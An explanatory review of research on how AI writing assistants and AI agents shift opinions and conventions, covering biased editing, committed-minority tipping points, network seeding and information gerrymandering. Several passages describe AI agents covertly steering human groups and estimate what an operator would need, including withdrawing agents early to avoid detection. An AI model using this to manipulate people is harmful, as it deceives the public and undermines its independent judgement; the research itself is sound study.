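An AI's editing bias can spread only if writers leave it uncorrected, and *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that they usually leave the AI's text unchanged. In the main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's rating, notes or full paragraph, and the writer could edit it until it reflected their opinion. Writers made changes only 23% of the time, mostly minor ones, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases.

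More than 10,000 other people then read the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. They rated writers as 4.5 points more extreme, on a 0-to-100 scale, when AI had helped. Most writers had said they would not want this, yet warning them about it did not make them edit more. Instructing the AI to preserve the writer's position also had no clear effect.

The researchers found a partial remedy, which was to generate several drafts and pick the one that software predicted would distort the writer's position least. This cut the extremity the AI added by about half. But writers then preferred the AI version in 49% of cases, down from 59%, so a company that wants people to like its writing assistant has a reason not to fix the problem.

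Edits that make writers sound more extreme affect a group differently from edits that pull everyone toward one neutral point. If 50 people are at 70 and 50 are at 30, moving each of them 4.5 points further from the middle leaves the average at 50. If 60 people are at 70 and 40 are at 30, the same shift raises the average from 54 to 54.9. Such edits exaggerate the lead of whichever side is ahead and make the two sides look further apart. Tsirtsis and colleagues recorded several edits of this kind, including one that turned a mildly feminist post into a strongly feminist one.

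In another experiment, with 7,996 readers, Röttger and colleagues found that AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinions 1.41 points further than those written without AI. The advantage was 2.87 points when AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, and too small to detect when AI had changed this little. Tsirtsis and colleagues leave this effect out of their model because they assume that an edit changes the opinion in a message but not how persuasive the message is. If one side of a debate used AI more than the other, its messages might gain influence even if the AI had no political bias.

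Writing with a biased assistant can also change the writer's own mind. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-3, instructed to argue for one side. In a later survey, 45% of those whose assistant favored social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

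Most participants did not notice the bias. When the assistant agreed with them, 10% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% when it disagreed. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help from the model, so they were not just accepting whatever it suggested.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work with two experiments in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), which Dolan describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026). In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, or about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions.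 Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before the writing task, so they could compare each person's opinions before and after it. The opinions of participants with AI help again moved toward the AI's position, while the control group's did not. Telling participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. About three-quarters of participants with AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

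In all these experiments on writers' attitudes, the researchers deliberately biased the assistant. In the 2023 study, 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported the chosen side. An ordinary assistant with an accidental bias would probably have a smaller effect. Williams-Ceci and colleagues also measured only short-term changes, so nobody knows whether months of use would strengthen the effect.

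If part of the change lasts, the Friedkin-Johnsen model could underestimate AI's influence, because it treats starting opinions as fixed. The group's average opinion might then never fully return to its old level, even after a platform removed a biased editor.

Experiments with people have found that writers accept AI edits, readers form a different impression of the writers, AI-assisted text persuades readers slightly more, and a strongly biased assistant can shift its users' views. But the amplification comes from influenced readers writing new messages that the AI edits again, and so far the evidence for that step comes from equations and simulations.

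### Groups of simulated people

Grisold and Schneider used language models instead of a formula to simulate repeated discussion. Each simulated person rated a controversial statement from 1 to 5, exchanged views with another simulated person and, in most versions, with an AI assistant, and then rated the statement again. This continued for seven more rounds, and each person remembered only the four most recent exchanges. The researchers ran 50,000 group discussions on 50 statements, such as whether parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children.

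Personalisation mattered much more here than in the experiments with real people. In mixed groups, an assistant that disagreed with each user changed the average rating by 0.123 points if it had no information about them, and by 0.211 points if it had a profile with details such as their religion. Giving it only the user's previous answer did not increase the effect, which was then 0.098 points. Profiles made little difference when the assistant was neutral.

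One likely reason for the difference from real people is that a simulated person is little more than a profile. An assistant given the profile has almost all the information there is about that person, whereas a few facts about a real voter leave out most of what shapes their opinions. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that influencing real groups requires detailed knowledge of their members.

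It also doesn't show that an assistant can steer a group toward a chosen result. An assistant that disagrees with everyone pushes supporters and opponents in opposite directions. Grisold and Schneider measured the size of each change and ignored its direction, so even random variation would produce a figure above zero.

Grisold and Schneider found that a neutral assistant changed ratings by 0.069 points in mixed groups and by 0.123 points in groups of similar people. They suggest that similar people push one another toward extreme views, and that a neutral assistant pulls them back toward the middle. The formula from Tsirtsis and colleagues implies something similar, because the AI's pull grows with the distance between its neutral point and the group's opinion. The same assistant could therefore moderate one group's views and barely affect another's.

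Language models may also behave differently from people in a group. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) tested how well several formulas, including the Friedkin-Johnsen model, predicted the opinions of language models that talked to one another. The predictions were accurate only when the formula included the models' own bias as well as the influence of their neighbors. Grisold and Schneider compared their results with discussions that had no assistant, which should remove much of any drift common to both. But the comparison can't show whether real people would give an assistant, or one another, as much weight as the simulated ones did.

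## How a committed minority can change a group's convention

A biased AI editor moves everyone in a group a little, whereas a few members who never change their minds can win over almost nobody for a long time and then almost everybody. Researchers call such members a committed minority, and the critical mass is the smallest committed minority that makes the rest of the group switch. An operator could use AI agents as this minority, since they can repeat one position for months at little cost.

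Most of this research concerns conventions, which are choices people make mainly because others make them, such as which side of the road to drive on.

### The naming game

In the naming game, a group with no leader tries to agree on a name for something by playing in pairs. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports a version played by 194 people, recruited online and divided into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired the players at random and showed them a picture of a face. Both players typed a name for it at the same moment. If the names matched, each player earned 10 cents; otherwise, each lost 10 cents. The players then saw what their partner had typed and moved on to another partner, with the same face.

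Participants earned nothing for group-wide agreement, but every group soon reached it. A participant whose recent partners have mostly typed "Mary" does best to type "Mary" next, which gives the next partner a reason to do the same.

A few players in each group were working for the researchers. Once the group had settled on a name, they all began typing the same alternative and stuck to it. They had no special status, and the others could not tell who they were. In five groups they made up at most 21% of the members, and they failed every time. By the last round, only 6% of the other players, on average, were using the new name. In the other five groups they made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the other players adopted the new name every time. In one case, a minority that succeeded had only one more person than a minority that failed.

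### Why the switch is sudden

Centola and colleagues explain this by proposing that each ordinary player remembers the last 12 names they heard and uses the most common one. This rule correctly predicted about 80% of the players' choices.

Let C be the committed share of the group and b the share of ordinary players who have adopted the new name. The chance that the next name a player hears is the new one is then

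q = C + (1 − C) × b

At first b is zero, so players hear the new name only from the minority. If C is 20%, the new name has about a 1.2% chance of winning in a player's memory of 12 names, with a coin toss to settle a tie. The few converts make the new name slightly more common, which produces a few more converts, but the process stalls when about 1.6% of ordinary players have switched.

If C is 25%, about 3.4% of ordinary players switch by the time everyone has heard 12 new names. The figure rises to 5.4% after another 12 names and 6.8% after 12 more. This time the growth never stalls. The share passes 10% after seven of these cycles, and by the sixteenth most ordinary players have switched. Nearly all the rest soon follow. The calculation puts the tipping point at 24.2%, as did Centola and colleagues' simulations of groups of 1,000 to 100,000. In a small group, chance can speed up or slow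 the process.

### Why some models give 10%

An often-quoted figure of 10% comes from *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011), which used equations and simulations rather than people. In its model, everyone starts with opinion B except a committed minority that holds A and never changes. At each step, a random speaker voices an opinion to a random listener. If the listener doesn't hold that opinion, they add it and now hold both. If they already hold it, both speaker and listener drop any other opinion.

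A supporter of B can therefore switch to A after hearing it only twice. Under Centola and colleagues' rule, A has to make up a majority of the last 12 names, which helps explain why the minority has to be larger. The critical mass in their model also depends on memory, rising from just over 10% if people remember only four names to 40% if they remember 100.

Xie and colleagues also calculated how long a committed minority takes to win over the whole group. Above the critical mass, the time grows with the logarithm of the group's size, so a group a thousand times larger takes only moderately longer. Below it, the time grows exponentially with the group's size, so a small minority would still win eventually, but in a large group that could take too long to happen in practice.

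The size of the minority needed depends on the model's assumptions. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) puts the critical mass at about 7% if only the listener updates. In one simulation from *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021), where people also meet in larger groups and do not always accept an agreement, one committed member out of 327 converted everyone else. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026), committed members move around a network instead of staying beside the same neighbours. The minority eventually won in most of these simulations, and its size mainly affected how long that took.

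Only the 25% figure comes from an experiment with people, and Centola and colleagues do not expect it to hold everywhere. Their result fits the idea of a tipping point well, but not the 10% prediction.

### Tipping points among AI agents

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 or 48 AI agents, running on the same language model, play the naming game with single letters as names. Each agent's instructions contained the rules, its most recent results and the goal of maximising its own score, which rose by 100 points for a match and fell by 50 for a mismatch. The agents did not know that they belonged to a group, but they still settled on a shared letter.

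The critical mass was 2% in one case, a single agent among 48 running on Llama 3, and 67%, a majority, in another with Llama 2. It varied mainly because groups leaned toward certain letters. A minority needed far more members to replace a letter the group tended to choose than one it tended to avoid. Some groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the letter they tended to avoid even with no committed agents present.

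Testing agents one at a time, with no history, would not always have revealed these leanings. Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M over Q 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. By their third interaction, they chose M 56.3% of the time, because they responded differently to the same run of successes and failures depending on which letter was involved. M then tended to become the group's convention.

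*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured the critical mass, the committed share of a group needed to change its convention, between every pair in a set of eight words for emotions. In a group of DeepSeek agents, a minority of 3% could move the group from one word to another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. As groups grew, the critical mass rose or fell before levelling off.

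A minority could first move the group to a third word and then to the word it wanted, but fewer than 10% of these two-step routes needed fewer committed agents in total than a direct attempt. More often, it helped just to make a third word available without promoting it, because the extra option could make the established word easier to replace.

These agents could all meet one another. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents using response patterns recorded from four language models, and compared full mixing with networks in which agents had fixed neighbours. Under full mixing, a randomly placed minority typically had to make up 29% of the group to displace a word that Phi-4 agents preferred, but only 13% was needed when each agent had four neighbours. For Llama 3.1 agents, the required share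 instead rose from 24% to 31%. The committed agents' positions in the network mattered even more than the network's shape.

These results can't establish a threshold for humans, but they suggest that the 25% found in the human experiment depends partly on the names used. Centola and colleagues deliberately had the minority promote names that had often won in earlier games, so that the new name would be about as attractive as the old one. A less natural name might have needed a larger minority.

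### People and AI agents in the same group

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had people and AI agents play a game together. They recruited 127 people from Chinese universities. Each group had 24 members, who played 40 rounds in random pairs. In each round, both partners wrote an English sentence describing the same tangram, a figure made of geometric shapes, rather than choosing a name for it. They then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the sentences were. Higher scores earned more money. The participants knew that any partner might be an AI agent, but not how many agents there were.

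Five of the groups differed only in the share of agents. The researchers measured agreement as the average similarity of the sentences in the final round.

| Share of AI agents | AI agents | People | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 24 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 3 | 21 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 8 | 16 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 18 | 6 | 0.73 |

The effect depended on the number of agents. With three, the group agreed slightly more than people did without agents, and the agents adapted to the people. With eight or twelve, agreement fell because neither side fully adapted to the other. With 18, agreement recovered, but now the people had moved toward the agents' way of describing things. The descriptions also changed, from a sitting rabbit in the group with three agents to lists of triangles and squares in the group with 18.

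In the group with eight agents, the agents made up 33.3% of the members and, according to the researchers, contributed 60.7% of the final words. The researchers took the words that survived to the end and counted who used them in the first three rounds after they appeared. They then adjusted the counts for the number of people and agents, so a score of 50% means that an average agent contributed as much as an average person. A score of 60.7% means that an average agent contributed roughly one and a half times as much. Without the adjustment, the eight agents would account for about 44% of those early uses, which is more than their share of the group but not a majority.

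The agents influenced ideas less. A similar score for the underlying concepts, such as seeing an animal rather than a set of shapes, was about 36% in this group, so an average agent contributed less than an average person. When agents made up 75% of the group, the score reached 100%.

The agents' advantage seems to come from their similarity. Before any interaction, they described the figure similarly, while people's descriptions varied widely. In the first half of the game, the agents also adopted less from their partners than people did. They therefore kept pushing toward similar descriptions, although no one had told them to cooperate. When the researchers repeated the 33.3% condition with a weaker model, whose descriptions were less consistent, agreement rose to 0.73 and the agents had less influence.

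Most of these agents were willing to adapt, so they were not a committed minority. The closest test was another group, also one-third AI, in which the researchers told the agents to keep their own wording. Final agreement was 9.6% lower than with ordinary agents, although the stubborn agents had much more influence on the concepts. A third is well above the 25% at which critical-mass theory might predict a takeover, but this experiment is not strictly comparable with Centola and colleagues'. Their minority challenged a name that everyone already used, and partners either matched or didn't. Here nobody had agreed on anything yet, and two different sentences could still earn a partial reward.

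In the groups where AI agents made up half the members or fewer, participants were less willing to adopt a sentence if they thought an agent had written it. This reluctance disappeared in the group with 75% agents, but people there agreed less with the final description than those in the group with three agents. They seem to have gone along with it because it benefited them, which means a group's convention can change even if its members aren't persuaded that the new one is better.

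The evidence is thin. Only 79 of the 127 participants were in the five groups that compared different shares, with one group for each share. The drop at 33.3% could reflect the particular 16 people in that group, and the findings at 75% come from only six people. All the groups described the same figure, and participants had no reason to care what they called it.

### From names to politics

After Xie and colleagues published their 10% result, one of them, Boleslaw Szymanski, told Communications of the ACM that it also held for "important opinions, like political views". Their paper makes a narrower claim, that the model suits situations in which people lose little by changing their opinion or change it without deliberating.

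Political disputes often don't meet that condition. In the naming game, a player who sticks to the old name after everyone else has changed loses money in every round. Someone who opposes abortion in a town that supports it may lose some friends, but may also have a church and family who share that view, and may believe it would be wrong to abandon it. The models also tend to assume that ordinary members have no preference of their own, as *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024) states explicitly. In the basic version of these models, only the minority is committed, whereas both sides of a political dispute have people who will never change.

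The table shows how much this matters by changing one assumption at a time in the calculation with a memory of 12 names. The results are for a large group whose members are paired at random, with unlimited time.

| Change to the group | Committed minority needed |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| 10% of the group will never give up the old name | 25% |
| 25% of the group will never give up the old name | 29% |
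| Ordinary members slightly prefer the old name, so it wins every tie | 29% |
| Ordinary members value a match on the old name twice as much | 43% |

Committed opponents make less difference than one might expect, because the ordinary members only want to match others. But if the two committed camps together make up more than about 63% of the group, the tipping point disappears, and each new recruit to a camp wins over only a few others. *Evolution of opinions on social networks in the presence of competing committed groups* (2011), which models this kind of contest, also finds that the type of transition depends on the sizes of the two camps.

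The size of the minority needed depends on how much members value each convention. Centola and colleagues report that a minority can still win when everyone values the old convention twice as much as the new one, but it then has to be almost half the group. When ordinary members valued the new convention twice as much as the old one in the researchers' simulations, fewer than 10% of the group could switch the rest to it.

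Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied people who did have preferences. These preferences shifted gradually, so each participant had to weigh the benefit of leaving the old norm against the penalty for standing out. In 96% of the experimental societies, a threshold model like the one behind Granovetter's imaginary riot correctly predicted whether the norm would change. When participants could set the penalty themselves, they set it too high, and harmful norms survived.

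This supports the idea of tipping points and shows why many groups never reach one. It also suggests that a committed minority would have the best chance in a group whose members privately want a change but are afraid to go first, and a much smaller chance in a group that is happy with its norm.

*Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) presents a model in which the same intervention can tip a population into a new behaviour, have little effect or provoke a backlash, depending on what people want and how burdensome the behaviour is for them. Loyalty to a group is another obstacle to tipping (Sönke Ehret and colleagues, *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, 2022), and for many voters a political party is such a group.

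### Committed AI agents in a political discussion

He and colleagues studied political debates, but with simulated people. They had language models play 200 Reddit users, based on real users' posting histories, and discuss abortion, capitalism, feminism or Brexit for 50 rounds. Then they added AI agents that always argued against the initial majority's position. In the abortion debate, an effect appeared only once there were 40 agents, or one participant in six.

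The threshold that He and colleagues measured is the point at which a committed minority's effect becomes visible, whereas the critical mass that Centola and colleagues measured is the point at which the minority takes over the group. With 80 agents, the committed minority made up 29% of all participants, which would have been enough to take over in the naming game, but it did not win over most of the simulated people on any of the four topics.

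The results also depended heavily on the subject. Opposition to capitalism rose from 2% to 35%, and opposition to abortion from 7.5% to 20%. Opposition to feminism rose only from zero to 0.5%, and the few supporters who changed position mostly stopped expressing a clear view. On Brexit, where most of the simulated people had no clear position, support rose from 8% to 29.5%.

A committed minority's influence seems to depend on how much of the discussion comes from it, rather than on how many members it has. When 80 agents posted in only every eighth round, their effect almost vanished. In a separate test with 50 simulated people, one AI agent whose posts everyone could see raised opposition to abortion from 10% to 43%. Share of the discussion also matters in the naming game, because players respond to the names they hear and not to the number of people using them.

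The researchers then withdrew the 80 agents partway through. If the agents left after round 10, opposition to abortion ended only 1 percentage point higher than without them. If they left after round 30, it ended 5.5 points higher, about the same as if they had stayed, apparently because the simulated people were by then sustaining the new opinions among themselves. Flint and colleagues found something similar in the naming game with three words. Where a direct takeover was possible, the committed agents could often leave early and their word would still take over. But in 3% to 13% of cases, leaving early let the third word take over instead.

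An operator who could leave after the group had changed would be harder to catch, because later investigators would find only sincere supporters. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with human participants, so it is unknown whether real people would keep an opinion after the operator left. The simulated people may just be following the most recent posts.

### What a threshold does to the price of influence

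Half the effort brings roughly half the result when persuading individuals, but it may bring almost nothing when a group has a threshold. In the 12-name model, a minority of 20% converts fewer than 2% of the others, while one of 25% eventually converts nearly everyone. An operator who stops just short of the threshold therefore wastes the money, but one who can afford the larger minority gets most of the group without having to persuade each member separately.

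To make up a quarter of a group, an operator needs one account for every three ordinary members. That is 10 accounts for a chat group of 30 people, 333 for a town of 1,000, and 20 million for a country of 60 million. The accounts must also take part as actively as everyone else. An AI agent can post far more than a person, so fewer accounts might be enough, but only if the platform shows their posts widely and nobody becomes suspicious.

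The operator needs little information about individuals, since every committed agent gives everyone the same message. Information about the group is more valuable, because the critical mass depends on how people mix, how long they remember and what they already prefer. Andreoni and colleagues could predict tipping so well partly because they ran the experiment and knew what each participant stood to gain. An outsider would have to guess what the members of an online forum stand to gain.

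Members who switch to the new convention switch completely, even if some of them privately dislike it. The operator saves effort by having to supply relatively few people, but this depends on the others having a strong reason to follow the same convention as the rest of the group.

A threshold therefore makes influence easier in small groups choosing between options nobody feels strongly about, such as which term or hashtag to use. It is more often an obstacle when the population is large or people are ready to defend their belief. Persuading individuals is safer in those cases because each success counts even if nobody else follows.

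## Whether influence spreads, and whether it matters who is reached first

In the naming game, anyone can meet anyone. Outside the laboratory, people mostly hear from the same few friends, relatives and colleagues, so a new opinion has to spread through those relationships. This could make a group easier to influence, because an AI system that persuades one person may reach that person's friends without contacting them. But the influencer might also need to know who is friends with whom.

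### One contact or several

A simple contagion, such as a cold or a piece of news, can spread through a single contact. In a complex contagion, people adopt something only after several of their contacts have. Damon Centola and Michael Macy gave risky social movements, avant-garde fashions and unproven technologies as examples in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007).

Imagine 12 people sitting around a clock face, one at each hour. Each is friends with the two nearest people on each side, so everyone has four friends. Two people, called seeds, adopt a new idea at the start, and everyone else adopts it once two of their friends have.

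If the seeds sit at 1 and 2 o'clock, the people at 12 and 3 are friends with both, so they adopt the idea in the first round. The people at 11 and 4 follow in the second, and after five rounds everyone has adopted it. If the seeds sit at 1 and 7, they have no friends in common, so nobody has two friends who have adopted the idea, and it never spreads.

| Friends needed before a person adopts | Seeds at 1 and 2 | Seeds at 1 and 7 |
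|---|---|---|
| One | Everyone adopts after three rounds | Everyone adopts after two rounds |
| Two | Everyone adopts after five rounds | Nobody else adopts |

Real people don't follow such strict rules. *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (Wan, Riedl and Lazer, 2024) models each contact as having a low chance of success until a person has met enough adopters, and a higher chance after that. Suppose the first friend succeeds 20% of the time and the second 80%. In the first round, seeds at 1 and 2 convert 2.1 people on average, and seeds at 1 and 7 convert 1.6. If the first friend succeeds 30% of the time, the separated seeds do slightly better, converting 2.4 people against 2.3, because they reach eight people rather than four.

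Wan and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between reach and reinforcement. They simulated clustered networks, in which a person's friends tend to know one another, and random networks, in which they usually don't. Even under the conditions that most favoured clustering, clustered networks beat random ones by a 5% margin in only 22% of cases. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) supports this and shows that ties between distant parts of a network speed up spread when people occasionally adopt without enough reinforcement.

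The kind of contagion depends on what is spreading. Larson, Lewis and Rodríguez (2018), in *From Chatter to Action*, gave some people in rural Uganda useful information and studied how it travelled by word of mouth. The information spread by simple contagion, but the behaviour it was meant to encourage did not. Researchers also disagree about what counts as reinforcement. *Exercise contagion in a global social network* compares three theories, based on the number of friends who have adopted the behaviour, the number of separate social circles those friends come from, and the number of friends two people share.

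Starting in many places at once may therefore help someone spread a rumour, but someone who wants people to join a risky protest may do better to concentrate on one neighbourhood or friendship group.

### Why similar friends are weak evidence of influence

Friends often have similar opinions and habits, but that doesn't show that they influenced one another, because people also tend to befriend others like themselves. Researchers call this tendency homophily.

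Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, imagine two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey's example may have inspired Ian, they may have become friends because they both love thrills, or the bridge may be collapsing beneath them. Knowing that Joey jumped first doesn't show that he influenced Ian, since a shared love of thrills could have led both to jump, Joey a little earlier. Shalizi and Thomas proved that observation alone cannot generally separate influence from homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties, unless researchers make strong assumptions or can measure the traits that link the friendship to the behaviour.

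The resulting error can be large. In *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, Eckles and Bakshy (2017) estimated how much Facebook users influenced what their friends shared, using both a randomised experiment with 220 million observations and 677 million observations from outside the experiment. Simple observational estimates overstated the influence by 320%, so a true effect of one percentage point would have looked like 4.2 points.

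Adjusting for age, sex and similar details barely reduced the error. Adjusting for a closely related past behaviour removed 91% of it, and adjusting for more than 3,700 past behaviours removed over 97%. A platform with detailed records can therefore sometimes estimate influence well without an experiment, but outside researchers rarely have such records. If a campaign's message appears among many groups of friends, it may have spread from one to another, or it may have reached people who already thought alike.

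### Two elections on Facebook

An experiment avoids this problem by choosing at random who receives a message and then checking whether their friends change. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports one run on the day of the 2010 American congressional elections. About 60 million Facebook users saw a reminder to vote, a button to tell others they had voted, and pictures of up to six friends who had already pressed it. Another 611,000 saw the same reminder without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no reminder.

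The researchers then checked public voting records for 6.3 million users. Those who saw the reminder with their friends' pictures were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than those who saw nothing. The version without pictures had no detectable effect.

Each close friend who received the reminder with pictures also raised a person's chance of voting by 0.22 percentage points. Bond and colleagues defined close friends as the roughly ten people each user interacted with most on Facebook. Other Facebook friends affected whether people pressed the button but had no detectable effect on whether they voted. The indirect votes therefore seem to have come through relationships that also existed offline.

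*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election, with a narrower definition of a close friend.

| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in a recipient's chance of voting | 0.39 points | 0.24 points |
| Further rise for each close friend who received the message | 0.22 points | 0.10 points |
| Average number of close friends | About 10 | About 5 |
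| Estimated votes from recipients themselves | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Estimated votes from their close friends | 280,000 | 180,000 |

An experiment that measured only the recipients would have missed between two-thirds and four-fifths of the estimated votes. However, the estimates for friends are rough. Chance alone could easily have produced an apparent effect of up to 0.17 points per friend in 2010 and 0.07 points in 2012, and the measured effects were not much larger. Multiplying them by millions of friendships also multiplies any error.

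Facebook showed almost everyone the same reminder and automatically added the faces of each user's friends. It did not have to find influential users or write a different message for each person. In this case, information about a person's friendships seems to have mattered more than the reminder itself.

The extra votes in 2010 came to about 0.14% of the voting-age population. The reminder favoured neither party, so there is no reason to think it changed who won. But a platform could affect a close result, without changing anyone's opinion, by showing such a reminder only to people who probably support one party.

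### Choosing the first people in schools and villages

Two other field experiments tested whether it helps to start with well-connected people. The first, described in *Changing Climates of Conflict* (Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow, 2020), took place in 56 New Jersey middle schools with 24,191 students. In 28 randomly selected schools, the researchers invited a small group of students, 26 on average, to campaign against bullying and other conflict.

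Princeton University's *Students with influence over peers reduce school bullying by 30 percent* (2016) describes how groups of students campaigned against bullying. They put up posters, used hashtags such as "#iRespect" on Instagram, and gave orange wristbands to students they saw helping others or stepping in to stop a conflict. A survey had asked everyone in the school whom they spent time with, and the 10 percent of students named most often counted as "social referents". The number of social referents in each campaign group was random. Paluck noted that some were at the centre of the school's conflicts and that adults would not have chosen them all.

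*Changing climates of conflict* (2016) reported that disciplinary reports of conflict were 30% lower in the schools with a campaign, and that the effect was stronger when the group included more social referents. In a 2018 *Correction*, Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow lowered the figure to 25% and noted that the overall effect was not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain it. The experiment offers some support for starting with students who attract attention, but it doesn't firmly establish that the programme reduced conflict.

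The second experiment involved about as many people but ran for longer. Airoldi and Christakis (2024), in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, studied 24,702 people in 176 isolated Honduran villages. Health workers visited selected households every month for 22 months to teach them about pregnancy, birth and child health. The share of households they visited ranged from none to all, depending on the village.

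In half the villages, the researchers chose households at random. In the other half, they started with a random household and then chose one of its friends at random. The friends people name tend to be better connected than the people who name them, because someone with many friends is named by many people (the "friendship paradox"). An influencer can use this method without mapping the village's friendships.

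The researchers measured 117 kinds of knowledge, attitude and practice. For 34 of them, choosing friends achieved the same result with detectably fewer households, an average reduction of 7.4% of the village. When the researchers counted only households that had received at least 15 of the visits, choosing friends helped with 93 of the 117 measures, but the average reduction fell to 2.9%. Choosing friends helped most when the health workers visited only a small part of the village, and made little difference when they visited nearly everyone.

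Some effects reached the friends of friends of those visited. Knowledge spread more readily than practices, which fits the pattern in Uganda. Alexander, Forastiere and colleagues (2022) also found, in *Algorithms for seeding social networks can enhance the adoption*, that using the social network to choose whom to reach first in urban India increased adoption of a health measure, partly among people they had not targeted.

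Airoldi and Christakis suggest that reaching part of a population could have the same effect as reaching all of it. They often found no statistically detectable difference between partly and fully treated villages, but this doesn't show that the results were equal. On some measures there was also little room for a difference. For example, 98.7% of people in the fully treated villages said that a woman should be at least 18 when she has her first child, and the share was the same in villages where health workers had visited about a third of households, chosen at random.

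### Whether influential people are worth finding

In 2003, David Kempe, Jon Kleinberg and Éva Tardos turned the choice of seeds into a mathematical problem called influence maximisation. The task is to choose a fixed number of seeds in a known network so that the idea reaches the most people. In one of their models, the independent cascade, each person who adopts an idea gets one chance to pass it to each contact. New adopters get the same chance in the next step, and the process ends when a step produces none.

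Choosing the people with the most contacts does not always reach the most people, because their contacts may overlap. Suppose Ana reaches 10 people and Ben reaches 9, but 8 of Ben's contacts are also Ana's. Carla reaches only 5 people, none of whom knows Ana or Ben. Ana and Ben reach 11 people, while Ana and Carla reach 15.

Finding the best possible set of seeds in a large network can take an impractical amount of computing. Kempe and colleagues proved that adding one seed at a time, always the one that increases the spread most, achieves at least about 63% of the best possible spread. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a new seed adds less when there are already many others. A complex contagion can break this condition. On the clock face, when people need two friends to adopt first, a single seed converts nobody, so this method gives no reason to choose any particular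 first seed, even though adding a second seed beside it would lead to ten conversions.

In most of the simulations Duncan Watts and Peter Dodds published in 2007, cascades that began with the most influential tenth of people were only modestly larger than those that began with ordinary people. This led them to question whether highly influential people matter as much as marketers often assume. Large cascades depended mainly on having enough easily influenced people who then influenced others who were also easy to influence.

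The two results are compatible because Kempe and colleagues took people's receptiveness as given and asked whom to reach first, whereas Watts and Dodds studied when a cascade can become large. Choosing whom to reach first should help most when interest in an idea is moderate, since even the best choice will fail if nobody is interested and almost any choice will work if nearly everyone is eager.

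Real influence operations vary in how well they place their accounts. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) examined 4,116 chains of retweets from the 2019 British election. They compared how many ordinary users the coordinated accounts reached directly with how many the same number of accounts could have reached from the best positions. In larger chains, the accounts often reached only about 10% of that maximum.

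The researchers also examined accounts that a platform had removed for taking part in state-backed campaigns. They simulated independent cascades from these accounts' positions and from the most densely connected part of each network. In most of the Iranian campaigns and one from Ecuador, cascades spread more widely from the campaign's own positions. The Russian, Chinese and Thai campaigns generally did worse. The simulations estimate how far a post might travel, but not whether it would change anyone's mind.

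Someone who knows how people in a group are connected can choose whom to approach without knowing their ages, worries or opinions. But a full map of those connections is itself detailed personal information, and Paluck and colleagues had to survey every student to get one. A social media company already has much of it, while an outsider would have to collect it or use a shortcut such as asking people to name a friend. Even a perfect map doesn't show whether people are receptive. To judge that, the influencer needs at least a rough idea of what the group thinks.

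### How placement can decide a vote

Who is connected to whom can also change a group's decision even when nobody adopts a new idea. Suppose 12 voters, six for party A and six for party B, discuss the election in four group chats of three people. Each person sees how everyone in their chat plans to vote, then votes with that chat's majority.

| Arrangement | Chat 1 | Chat 2 | Chat 3 | Chat 4 | Final vote |
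|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | AAB | AAB | ABB | ABB | 6 to 6 |
| Favours A | AAB | AAB | AAB | BBB | 9 to 3 for A |
| Favours B | AAA | ABB | ABB | ABB | 9 to 3 for B |

The parties are the same size in every arrangement, and each voter hears from two people and is heard by two. Party A wins when its supporters form narrow majorities in three chats while half of B's supporters are together in the fourth, where they have nobody to convert. Alexander Stewart and colleagues named this effect information gerrymandering in 2019, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

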